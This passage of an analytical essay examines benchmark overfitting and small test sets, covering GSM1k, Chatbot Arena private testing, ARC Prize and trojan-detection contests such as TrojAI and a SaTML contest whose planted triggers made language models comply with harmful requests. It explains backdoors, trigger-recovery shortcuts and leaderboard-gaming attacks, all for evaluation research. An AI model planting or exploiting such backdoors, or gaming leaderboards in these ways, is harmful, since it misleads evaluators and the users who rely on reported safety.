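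The largest drops in score from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 points. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The strongest models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Some little-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard dropped substantially. Zhang and colleagues ran all the models themselves with a standard prompt, so developers could not have affected these results by choosing which scores to report.

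For a model with 80% accuracy, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points. An 8-point drop is therefore far too large to be luck, but a 2-point drop in one model could easily be. Small drops across one model family are also weaker evidence than they look, because related models tend to miss the same questions.

To look for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues calculated the probability that each model would produce the text of the GSM8K test set, averaged per character. A model trained on that text should give it a higher probability. Models that did so also tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the link considerably stronger.)

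Several models did not fit the pattern. Two versions of Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest and highest probabilities, yet similar drops. Math-Shepherd, a model trained with feedback on its reasoning steps, had one of the largest drops but a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had high probabilities and almost no drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination was only part of the cause, and suggest that developers may also have used benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to release. That would be adaptive overfitting, but the study could not measure how much each cause contributed.

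Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned only that model's training data. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen some of them before.

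These results describe models from 2024 and earlier. By June 2024, the best models scored over 95% on GSM8K, which left little room to compare them. Zhang and colleagues had promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, after which new models could train on it. For newer models, the ARC Prize puzzles provide more useful evidence, because their organisers kept making new hidden tasks.

### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

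Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023, has no fixed questions. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ such that

probability that model i beats model j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The Arena then converts these strengths to a scale like the one used for chess ratings, on which a model with a 50-point lead over another wins about 57% of the votes between them.

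New prompts every day should make the Arena hard to overfit, but developers can still choose which results to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025) examined records of 2 million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that the Arena let some companies test several unnamed versions of a model at once, without having to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 private versions on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues found none from academic labs in that period.

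If a company publishes only its best score, winner's bias inflates that score. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper gives two different sizes for it. The main text reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, while a summary reports about 100 points from testing 10.

Their experiment on the real Arena gives a better idea of the size of the effect. They submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so 17 points is the kind of difference chance often produces. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average, which is enough to pass several rivals but much less than either simulated figure.

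They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. Part of that 38-point gap may reflect a real difference in quality. If so, a company that picks the better version improves its product as well as its score, at least for the kind of people who vote on the Arena. If the Arena ignored the private votes and scored the published model only on new ones, the effect of luck would fade but any real difference would remain.

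Private testing also provides data, because a company that runs its own model on the Arena sees every prompt sent to it. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one private version to three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others. A Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of all votes on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka.

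This data is useful because some prompts recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. To estimate the advantage of having the data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge in place of the voters.

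| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues interpret the higher win rate as overfitting to the Arena, because the MMLU score did not rise with it. Training on the test task would explain the result at least as well, since practice on chat prompts should help with other chat prompts, and there is little reason to expect it to help with multiple-choice questions. Some of the gain could also be contamination, because ArenaHard comes from the same stream of prompts. The experiment didn't use votes from real people, so it can't show how many places a model would gain on the Arena itself. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the related concern that models may adapt to the formats and topics popular with Arena voters.

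The paper discloses that several of its authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. In December 2024, the Arena's operators published a policy promising to show models at a consistent rate, but Singh and colleagues report that differences continued afterwards. They recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and cap the number of private versions, for example at three per company. Publishing every score would let readers see how many attempts lay behind a company's best result, though the company could still get lucky.

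### The ARC Prize test sets

Adaptive overfitting needs a fixed test set, and few have been reused as heavily for their size as ARC Prize's. In each ARC task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In the organisers' report, *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) say that four competitions since 2020 produced roughly 10,000 scores on the 100 private tasks. The true number may well be higher, because the 2024 contest alone received 17,789 entries.

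The organisers had reason to worry, since in theory entrants can easily overfit a 100-item test set with that many exact scores. But the majority-vote attack would not work on ARC, because the answer to each task is a whole grid and a random grid is practically never right. Entrants could learn something only from the scores of programs that already solved some of the tasks.

The organisers' figures allow a rough check for overfitting. In mid-2024 they added another 100 hidden tasks, called the semi-private set, to test commercial models. The ARChitects, who won in 2024, scored 53.5% on the heavily reused private set and 56.0% on the semi-private set, according to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) in *ARC-AGI-2*. The 2020 winner scored 20% on the private set and 17% on the semi-private set. Chance could produce differences of 5 to 7 points between two sets of this size, and the sets may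 not be equally hard. Two entries can't rule out some overfitting, but neither shows the large drop that theory allows.

Comparisons with the published tasks show larger gaps. The 2024 organisers treated a difference of more than 10 points between public and semi-private scores as a sign of overfitting.

| System | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15.3 points |
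| Jeremy Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | 4.9 points |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | −1 point |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 21% | 18% | 3 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 7 points |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 points |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 points |

Only one system crossed that line. The four commercial models, which the organisers tested with a simple prompt, also scored an average of 4.4 points lower on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones. The public tasks were probably a little easier, or the models had seen some of them in training. Subtracting those 4.4 points reduces the largest gap to about 11 points, or two standard errors.

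The new version, ARC-AGI-2, has 120 public, 120 semi-private and 120 private evaluation tasks. Entrants see their scores on the semi-private tasks during the contest, and the private tasks decide the final result, much as on Kaggle. To make the three sets equally hard, the organisers tested candidate tasks on 407 people and matched the sets so that average human accuracy differed by at most one point. They also removed tasks that a single program could probably solve together. They preferred to put newly written tasks in the hidden sets, so the split was not random. Sets that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models, especially if older tasks in one set were already on the web.

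Scores fell sharply at first, from 53% on the old semi-private tasks to 3% on the new ones for OpenAI's o3, and from 56% to 2.5% for the ARChitects' entry. These drops don't show whether the systems had overfitted, because the organisers had made the new tasks harder on purpose. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best private score in the 2025 contest was 24%, after 15,154 entries.

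Systems built on commercial models soon did much better. The system in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) scored 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. Land suggests that the unfamiliar tasks, a ban on tools in the official run and faults in OpenAI's service all contributed to the gap. With 120 tasks in each set, a 3-point gap could also be due to chance.

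*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, finds drops of 10 to 20% from public to private scores, but only 13 of the 66 papers it covers report both. The other 53 might have larger drops, which can't be checked from the published scores. Entrants also have to wait for private results, so *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (November 2026) could report only a semi-private score.

### When hidden questions are too familiar

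Hiding the tasks does not stop a developer from training a model on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organisers' paper on the next version, describes how this could work. A model writes new tasks in the ARC style, solves them, keeps the solutions that a program can confirm, and trains on its own reasoning. Repeating this millions of times would cover most of the kinds of tasks in the hidden set without the developer seeing any of them.

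The organisers believe that something like this had happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. Their evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code, in which 3 stands for green, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that the model had learned from ARC data, which is unsurprising because much of it is public. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how much this raised the model's score.

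They call the problem a new form of overfitting, and they doubt whether a high score still shows an ability to handle unfamiliar problems. Their fresh tasks would not necessarily expose this overfitting, because a model trained on one kind of task may do just as well on new tasks of that kind.

ARC-AGI-3 therefore deliberately uses hidden tasks that differ from the public ones. It consists of small games without instructions, 25 of them public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The hidden games are harder and have mostly different rules. The official leaderboard reports only systems that, as far as the organisers can tell, nobody has specially prepared for the games.

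The organisers support this rule with an experiment in which researchers built harnesses, the software that connects a model to a game, while working with only three of the public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a game outside those three, but left it at 0% on another game outside them. This shows uneven transfer, though the organisers conclude that such preparation does not carry over to unseen games. According to ARC Prize (2026), one prize-winning entrant in the 2026 contest also found that tests on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores.

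In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on the semi-private games. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, as Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The 37-point difference comes from the harness, not from reused tasks or memorised answers, since both runs used the same model and the same games. ARC Prize publishes the two kinds of result separately and labels them. A company that quoted only the higher figure would be reporting selectively, even if both scores were accurate.

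### Can rankings still be trusted?

In the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Hardt accepts many of the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including that researchers may overfit to them, but argues that they helped the field advance anyway. Hardt attributes their success to their rankings, which mostly held up in the ImageNet era even when accuracies did not, and adds that language models now threaten those rankings.

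One threat to a leaderboard's reliability is that some models have had more training relevant to the test than others. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student beats a stronger one by cramming. The proposed remedy is to train every model on the same task material just before the test, so that all are well prepared.

Suppose model A has practised on thousands of similar puzzles and scores 80%, while model B has not and scores 75%. After both train on the same puzzles, A scores 82% and B scores 88%. Hardt's method would rank B first, which is useful to a researcher who wants to know which way of building models is better. Someone who has to use one of the models without further training should still choose A.

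The ARC Prize organisers want the opposite of Hardt's remedy. They think a test of general intelligence should measure how a model copes with a problem that nobody has prepared it for, and giving every model equal practice would hide this ability. This is a strong objection if the aim is to measure adaptability. But their approach needs a steady supply of tasks unlike any that developers have practised on, and a developer who guesses the new format can practise for it. Hardt's approach can use old tasks, but outsiders can apply it only to models they can train.

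The GSM1k results also suggest that the crisis may be less severe for the leading models. These models scored almost as well on GSM1k's new questions as on GSM8K, so contamination and adaptive overfitting had not greatly distorted their GSM8K scores. This does not answer Hardt's point about preparation, because the two tests have the same kind of questions and the same practice helps on both.

Hardt's second concern is that language model leaderboards combine many tasks into one ranking. Allouah and Duchi showed with their attacks that scores on several criteria can make adaptive overfitting easier. Hardt instead points out that adding weak models to a popular leaderboard can change the order of the best ones, even though the best models themselves are unchanged.

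Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to deliberately train on, using the test data, to top a whole leaderboard. They assumed that this training puts the developer's model first on each chosen task. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks on which the Open LLM Leaderboard ranked 4,507 models, the typical model needed 13 tasks if the leaderboard averaged the scores, and 22 if it used the mean win rate, which is the average share of other models that a model beats. On MMLU's 57 subjects, the numbers were 16 and 44.5.

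Mean win rate is therefore much harder to rig this way, since a huge lead on a few tasks can't make up for losses on the rest. But it depends on which other models are on the list, so it has the weakness that Hardt describes. A plain average does not, because adding a weak model leaves the other models' averages unchanged.

Hardt's third concern is that models are becoming too capable for people to grade. Using another model as the judge saves labour, but model judges tend to favour their own answers. Researchers can correct some of this bias with a small set of human grades. But when the models under test are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would.

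## What goes wrong when a safety contest has a small test set?

Contests in AI safety often have small test sets, partly because human grading is expensive. An organiser who needs an expert to judge every item can rarely afford thousands of items. *TDC 2023 Update* (Mazeika, 2023) reports that in a 2023 contest on getting language models to produce harmful output, human graders decided the final ranking of only the top ten teams.

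In other contests, each test item takes a lot of work to make. In a trojan detection contest, for example, each item is a whole trained model. A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone has secretly planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Entrants build detectors, programs that examine a model and estimate the probability that it has a trojan. The organiser has to train every model, plant a trojan in about half of them, check that the models otherwise behave normally, and run every entrant's detector on all of them.

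The largest series of such contests was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), reports 19,264 models across 27 rounds. The organisers produced another 28,235 but left them out because they were not accurate enough or were surplus. Even so, the average test set had only about 200 models. The table gives the sizes for the first nine rounds and some later ones.

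| Round | Type of model | Training | Test | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (June 2020) | Image classifiers | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 (August 2020) | Image classifiers | 1,104 | 144 | 144 |
| 3 (December 2020) | Image classifiers | 1,008 | 288 | 288 |
| 4 (February 2021) | Image classifiers | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| 5 (March 2021) | Review classifiers | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| 6 (April 2021) | Review classifiers | 48 | 480 | 480 |
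| 7 (May 2021) | Models that find names in text | 192 | 384 | 384 |
| 8 (September 2021) | Question answering | 120 | 360 | 360 |
| 9 (January 2022) | All three language tasks | 210 | 420 | 420 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 121 | 185 | 180 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 12 | none |
| October 2024 | Large language models | 11 | 136 | none |

The test sets were smallest for language models, the models people now worry about most. The 24 language models from April 2024 took up 305 gigabytes, more than all 1,392 image classifiers in Round 2. With 12 test models, a detector with 80% accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 23 percentage points.

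### Fewer independent items than models

Even these counts can overstate how informative a test set is. If all the test models come from one parent model, a detector that works well on the parent will tend to work on all of them. The same problem arises when one author writes many questions from a single template, or when thousands of recordings come from seven people, as in one of the Kaggle outliers.

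A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective test-set size when n items come in groups of m:

effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between a detector's results on two items from the same group. Suppose 288 test models come from 12 parents, with 24 models from each. If ρ is 0.1, the effective size is 87, and if ρ is 0.3, it is 36. Making more models from the same 12 parents soon stops helping, because the effective size cannot exceed 12/ρ.

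TrojAI's organisers trained models from scratch whenever they could, partly because different random starting weights gave them more varied models. This was not feasible for language models, so they fine-tuned existing ones. Reese and colleagues note that fine-tuning many models from one source also makes trojans much easier to find, since a detector can look for unusual differences from the source model. A contest that uses a single source model can therefore overstate how well a detection method would work on a model of unknown origin.

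The European Space Agency's trojan contest shows how easily an analyst can overcount test items. Entrants had to reconstruct triggers hidden in 45 forecasting models, all fine-tuned from the same clean model. Each trigger was a pattern of 75 time steps in three channels, or 225 numbers, and the private score was the average error on 30 of the triggers. In *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) compared the 14 leading teams on all 6,750 private numbers, although these came from only 30 triggers. They could not separate the teams in places 6 to 12, but they called the order of the top five indisputable.

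The 6,750 numbers are not independent, because a method that misjudges a trigger's shape gets many of that trigger's 225 numbers wrong together. The comparison ranks the 14 teams on each number and averages each team's ranks. By the usual formula for such comparisons, two teams differ significantly if their average ranks are 0.24 places apart on 6,750 independent items. With only 30 independent items, one per trigger, they would have to be 3.6 places apart. The top five may well be in the right order, but this test greatly overstates the evidence for it.

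With 30 items, a single item can also change the top places. One of the private "triggers" was blank, to check that methods did not find a trojan where there was none. Because of how the organisers scaled the errors, an answer with no zeros would have received the maximum error on this item, adding 0.033 to the team's overall score. The winner scored 0.044 and the runner-up 0.051, so this mistake would have dropped the winner to fourth place. The runner-up's program could not solve the blank item, and the team set the answer to zero by hand.

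In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge for language models, entrants had to find about 1,000 triggers, all in one model. That many triggers can show precisely how well a method works on that model, but not whether it works on another. According to the contest's CodaLab page, the organisers did switch to a different model for the final phase, which at least tested the methods on a second one. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the winning team had a recall of only 0.167, meaning it recovered little of the planted triggers. The team had a 98.7% success rate at finding strings that forced the planted outputs, so most of the strings it found were not the planted triggers.

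### How TrojAI kept its test models hidden

In each TrojAI round, the organisers published the training models with their labels. The US standards agency NIST kept the test models on its own server and showed the scores on a public leaderboard. In most rounds it also kept a third set of models, called the holdout, which served the same purpose as Kaggle's private test data.

Entrants never received the test models, so they could not inspect them by hand. They uploaded their detector and all its software as a single file, and NIST's server ran it on an isolated machine without internet access and posted the score. A separate server ran detectors on a few of the public training models, so teams could fix crashes without using up a scored submission.

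Teams could submit about once every 12 hours, and Reese and colleagues recognised that teams might use the scores to work towards a better result step by step. Over 90 days a team could make 180 submissions. If the leaderboard had reported accuracy, a majority vote over 180 lists of random answers would, in theory, have scored about 74% on 288 test models. Hiding the models does not prevent this attack, because a program can compute a random but repeatable answer from each model's weights. But the team would have to cheat deliberately, and many of the entrants were research groups under contract to IARPA.

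TrojAI's main score in the early rounds was cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the detector gave to the right answer. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.693. On a small test set, this score is very sensitive to confident mistakes. If a detector gives the right answer a probability of 0.1% on one of 100 test models, that mistake adds 0.07 to its loss. In Round 1, the two best detectors on the test models were 0.025 apart. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and TrojAI later made AUC its main score.

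### Did TrojAI's entrants overfit?

The evaluation team ran the detectors submitted to Round 4 on that round's training, test and holdout models to check whether teams had fitted their detectors to the leaderboard. Much better scores on the test models than on the holdout models would suggest that they had.

Reese and colleagues plot three teams' results over time. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden groups. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and passed the programme's target for the round. The evaluation team often saw signs of overfitting to the training models, but concluded that the teams had not overfitted to the test set because test scores were not significantly better than holdout scores.

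They show these gaps only in graphs, but a later chapter lists losses for the best individual detectors. Three detectors were among Round 4's top five on both the test and the holdout models, and their losses were 0.001, 0.005 and 0.020 higher on the holdout. These differences are too small to be evidence of overfitting, since a detector that always assigns 90% probability to its answer and is right 91% of the time has a loss of 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.04 on 288 models.

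The same chapter covers the other early rounds. The table follows the individual detector with the best test score in each one.

| Round | Loss on test models | Loss on holdout models | Rank on holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.303 | 0.281 | 3rd |
| 2 | 0.324 | 0.389 | 2nd |
| 3 | 0.299 | about 0.317 | below 5th |
| 4 | 0.322 | 0.323 | 2nd |
| 5 | 0.252 | 0.241 | joint 1st |
| 6 | 0.255 | 0.296 | 1st |
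| 7 | 0.297 | 0.322 | 1st |
| 8 | 0.307 | 0.436 | 4th |
| 9 | 0.326 | 0.391 | 1st |

The chapter does not list the holdout loss for Round 3, but it can be calculated from the average change that Reese and colleagues give for the four image rounds. Some holdout scores are missing for Rounds 1, 2 and 9, so the ranks in those rounds could be lower than shown.

The test leader did worse on the holdout in seven of the nine rounds, and its loss rose by 0.035 on average. Winner's bias alone could produce a gap like this. The leader kept or shared first place in four rounds.

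In Round 8, by contrast, the leader's loss rose by 0.129, about two and a half standard errors for sets of 360 models. The other three detectors that made the top five on both the test and holdout sets also got worse, by 0.06 to 0.07. Either the holdout models happened to be harder or the teams had adapted to the test models. We can't tell which from the scores, because the detectors were similar and their losses would have risen together in either case. The overfitting analysis covered only Round 4, where the leader's loss changed less than in any other round, so its reassuring conclusion doesn't settle what happened in Round 8.

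The evaluation team also combined the best detectors of each round into one, fitting the weights directly to the labels of the test models. In Round 2, a combination of 12 detectors had a loss of 0.267 on the 144 test models and 0.716 on the holdout, which is worse than answering 50% every time. In Round 8, another combination's loss rose from 0.334 to 0.701. A few overconfident mistakes could account for much of these increases, but no detector from the teams, who saw only scores, got this much worse on the holdout.

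A bigger problem was that detectors worked only on the kind of model they had been built for. The evaluation team took the detectors from Rounds 2, 3 and 4, which all used image classifiers, and ran them on models from the other two rounds. One team's Round 3 detectors did well on Round 3 but poorly on Rounds 2 and 4. Another team's later detectors did better on other rounds than its earlier ones had. A holdout set from the same round can't reveal this weakness. NIST warns on the leaderboard's page that the scores apply only to the data set used and do not indicate how good a detector is in general.

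### What other trojan contests published

Few other trojan contests allow even this much analysis. The organisers' papers on the European Space Agency's contest, the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge and a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, give final scores but not development scores, so readers can't work out from them how far the rankings changed when the hidden scores came out.

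The 2022 challenge had large sets by the standards of the field. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes 3,000 networks for the detection track, half of them with trojans, divided evenly into training, validation and test sets. Each network was trained on one of four image collections, so the test set had 250 networks for each collection. Most winning teams used different methods for different collections. A claim that a method works on one type of network therefore rests on at most a few hundred examples.

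The winner had an AUC of 99.98% and the runner-up 99.96%. The test set had 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, which make 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network. The winner ranked about 50 of these pairs in the wrong order and the runner-up about 100. The whole difference could come from one trojaned network that the runner-up's detector wrongly ranked below 50 clean ones.

A final round then tested the detectors on 1,000 new networks with trojans designed to be hard to find. Two teams tied at 100%, and neither had been in the top three of the detection track. The earlier winner came third with 99.7%. This change in rank is not evidence of overfitting, because the final round used a different kind of trojan and only one of the four image collections.

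The SaTML contest had thousands of prompts but only five models. Its organisers had planted a different trigger in each model, a string of characters that made the model comply with harmful requests. Entrants submitted their best guess at each string. The organisers had released 500 prompts for development, and they tested each guess by adding it to 2,300 others that they had kept private. A separate model scored how safe the answers were, with lower scores for more harmful answers. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 valid submissions. The winner scored −33.4 and the runner-up −29.7.

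The 2,300 prompts measure precisely how well a given string works on a given model, but there are only five models on which to compare the teams' skill at finding triggers. The winner beat the runner-up on four of them. If two teams were equally good, one of them would still win on at least four models 38% of the time, and on all five 6% of the time.

The five models also had a common parent, which allowed a shortcut that both leading teams used. They looked for the word fragments whose internal representations differed most between the models, since those were likely to belong to a trigger. Rando and colleagues point out that a defender is unlikely to have several versions of a model with different trojans to compare.

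A more recent contest, the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), asked entrants to remove backdoors and averaged their scores over six tasks. The winner scored 90.98 and the runner-up 87.07. Each beat the other on three tasks, though the winner's leads were much larger. Second and third place were 0.31 points apart, while individual teams' scores varied by up to 27 points from task to task.

### How many items it takes to separate two entries

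Suppose one detector has a population accuracy of 90% and another 88%. An organiser wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If each detector gets its own random sample of models, the number of models needed for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. Every TrojAI round had less than a fifth of the required number of test models.

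The number is much lower if both detectors examine the same models, because only the models on which one is right and the other is wrong can separate them. If this happens on 6% of models, the better detector must be the one that is right on 4% and the worse one on 2%, to give a difference of 2 points. The organiser then needs about

n = (1.96 × √0.06 + 0.84 × √(0.06 − 0.02²))² / 0.02² ≈ 1,200

| Share of models on which exactly one detector is right | Models needed |
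|---|---|
| 2% (the better detector is never the one that is wrong) | about 390 |
| 6% | about 1,200 |
| 10% | about 2,000 |
| 19.6% (the detectors' mistakes are unrelated) | about 3,800 |

The saving depends on how similar the detectors are and disappears if their mistakes are unrelated. All these numbers are for independent models. If the effective size is a third of the actual number, the organiser needs three times as many.

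On 288 models, as in TrojAI's Round 4, the two detectors would disagree in this way on about 17. For the difference to be statistically significant, one detector would have to be right on at least 13 of these, but a true ratio of two to one gives an average split of about 11 to 6. The organiser would detect the difference less than 30% of the time. The true gap would have to be about 4 points for the organiser to have an 80% chance of detecting it with this many models.

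### Hiding more of the score

One might hope to protect a small test set with the Ladder, which reveals a new score only when it clearly beats the entrant's previous best. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, found that this can fail badly when data are scarce. They were interested in biomedical contests, where the test items are often patients and an organiser can't simply collect more. Their attack is for tasks in which entrants predict a number from many features:

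1. Fit a separate model to each feature, using the training data, and submit them all.
2. Find the last submission that improved the displayed score, and keep its feature.
3. Combine that feature with each of the others in turn, and submit all these models.
4. Again keep the feature behind the last improvement, and repeat.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues tried this attack on simulated data with 120 examples and 1,000 features. They had shuffled the values to be predicted, so no feature was really useful. The leaderboard score was the average squared error on about 40 of the examples, scaled so that always guessing the average would score about 1. After ten rounds of the attack, the displayed error had fallen to about 0.4, although the model could not really predict anything.

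This is consistent with the Ladder's guarantee, which allows an error on the order of 0.6 for 10,000 submissions and 40 items, too large to be useful for a score between 0 and 1. The attack also needs far more submissions than most contests allow. Ten rounds take 9,955 submissions, or about nine years at three a day. A second experiment used brain scans of 628 people from an Alzheimer's study, with the outcomes shuffled. Two to five rounds were enough to cause overfitting, though it was milder when the Ladder was set to require stronger evidence of an improvement.

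The attack works because the Ladder shows the actual score of each new best entry. Chaibub Neto and colleagues therefore proposed LadderBoot, which adds noise. When an entry sets a new best, LadderBoot scores it on b random samples of the test items, drawn with repeats allowed, and shows the average. If b is 1, the added noise is about as large as the score's own sampling error, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√b. Raising b gives honest entrants a better guide to their progress, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to tell which feature helped. LadderBoot did better than the Ladder in the researchers' experiments, but it adds noise to scores that are already noisy because the test set is small.

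Reducing the number of submissions is simpler. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge allowed five a day on the validation set but only five in total on the test set, according to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* page. On 288 items, a majority vote over five random lists would score about 54%, compared with 74% for 180 lists. A team may use up some of its few submissions on bugs, which TrojAI's separate server for catching crashes helps to avoid. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also object that strict limits make it harder for honest teams to improve their models. In the European Space Agency's contest the limit hardly mattered, since 217 teams made 1,520 submissions in three months, about seven each.

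### Final sets, ties and paired tests

The most reliable protection is a final test set that the organiser uses only once, but this is expensive when every item is a trained model. With a single test set of 576 hidden models, the accuracy estimate for a detector that is 80% accurate has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Reserving half of the models for the final raises this to 2.4 points on each half. If entrants make few submissions and have little to gain from cheating, the larger single set may rank them more accurately.

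The final set also has to stay unused. TrojAI eventually began keeping its rounds open to new submissions, and its evaluation team then ran the holdout on demand. Running it this way does no harm as long as the evaluators don't share the results.

An organiser can enlarge a test set by moving models into it from the training set. Between Rounds 5 and 6, TrojAI cut its training set from 1,656 models to 48 and kept the test set at about the same size. Its organisers did this to encourage methods that need few examples, but an organiser with a fixed budget could use the models saved to make scores more precise. Teams would then have less to learn from, which would put methods that need many labelled examples at a disadvantage.

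None of this will separate entries that are nearly equal, so organisers also need a fair way to declare ties. Printing a margin of error beside each score, as NIST does for TrojAI, helps but can mislead. On 1,200 models, the two detectors in the example would score 90 ± 1.7 and 88 ± 1.8. These ranges overlap, but a paired test on the same models would usually tell the detectors apart. The organiser should therefore count the models that only one detector gets right and check whether the split between them is too uneven to be due to chance.

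An organiser who compares the leader with ten rivals in this way must also allow for ten chances of a false alarm. Lowering the threshold for each comparison from 5% to 0.5% raises the number of models needed from about 1,200 to about 2,000. In most trojan contests, several entries would tie for first place. Sponsors may dislike splitting a prize, but someone who needs a detector can choose among tied entries on other grounds, such as speed. In the European Space Agency's contest, the winning program took 13 hours to examine the 45 models, while the runner-up's took one hour.

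## What changes when the test cases are adversarial?

An attacker studies the system first and then chooses a case likely to beat it. In the Kaggle contests and the rebuilt image collections, nobody picked test items by looking at what the competing models got wrong. The reassuring results all assume that the choice of test items does not depend on the model, which is not true of adversarial tests.

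Hiding half of the test set does not fix this. Suppose an organiser has a list of 1,000 attacks, 100 of each of ten kinds, and a defence always stops nine of the kinds and never stops the tenth. If the organiser splits the list at random, about 10% of the attacks get through on the public half and about 10% on the private half, so a Kaggle-style check shows no overfitting. But someone who tries one attack of each kind will succeed within ten attempts. Both scores correctly estimate how the defence does on that list, but not how often an attacker will succeed, because an attacker does not choose from the list at random.

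Adversarial tests mostly follow one of three designs, and overfitting means something different in each.

| Design | What overfitting means | What a private leaderboard can show |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed, hidden list of attacks | The defence has learned the quirks of known attacks | How well it stops other attacks from the same list |
| Cases collected because they beat a particular model | Entrants gain by making different mistakes from that model | How entries compare on that model's weak points |
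| Live attackers who respond to each defence | The defence stops the attackers it has met but not new ones | How well it held up against certain people with a certain amount of effort |

### Fixed lists of attacks

TrojAI used a fixed list of test cases, a hidden set of tampered models. Such a list can expose a defence that has only memorised the published attacks. A bad score is also informative, since a defence that fails against known attacks will fail against anyone who looks them up, but a good score is much less informative. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for researchers, describes tests that ignore the details of the defence as necessary but "of very limited utility", and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats them only as a baseline.

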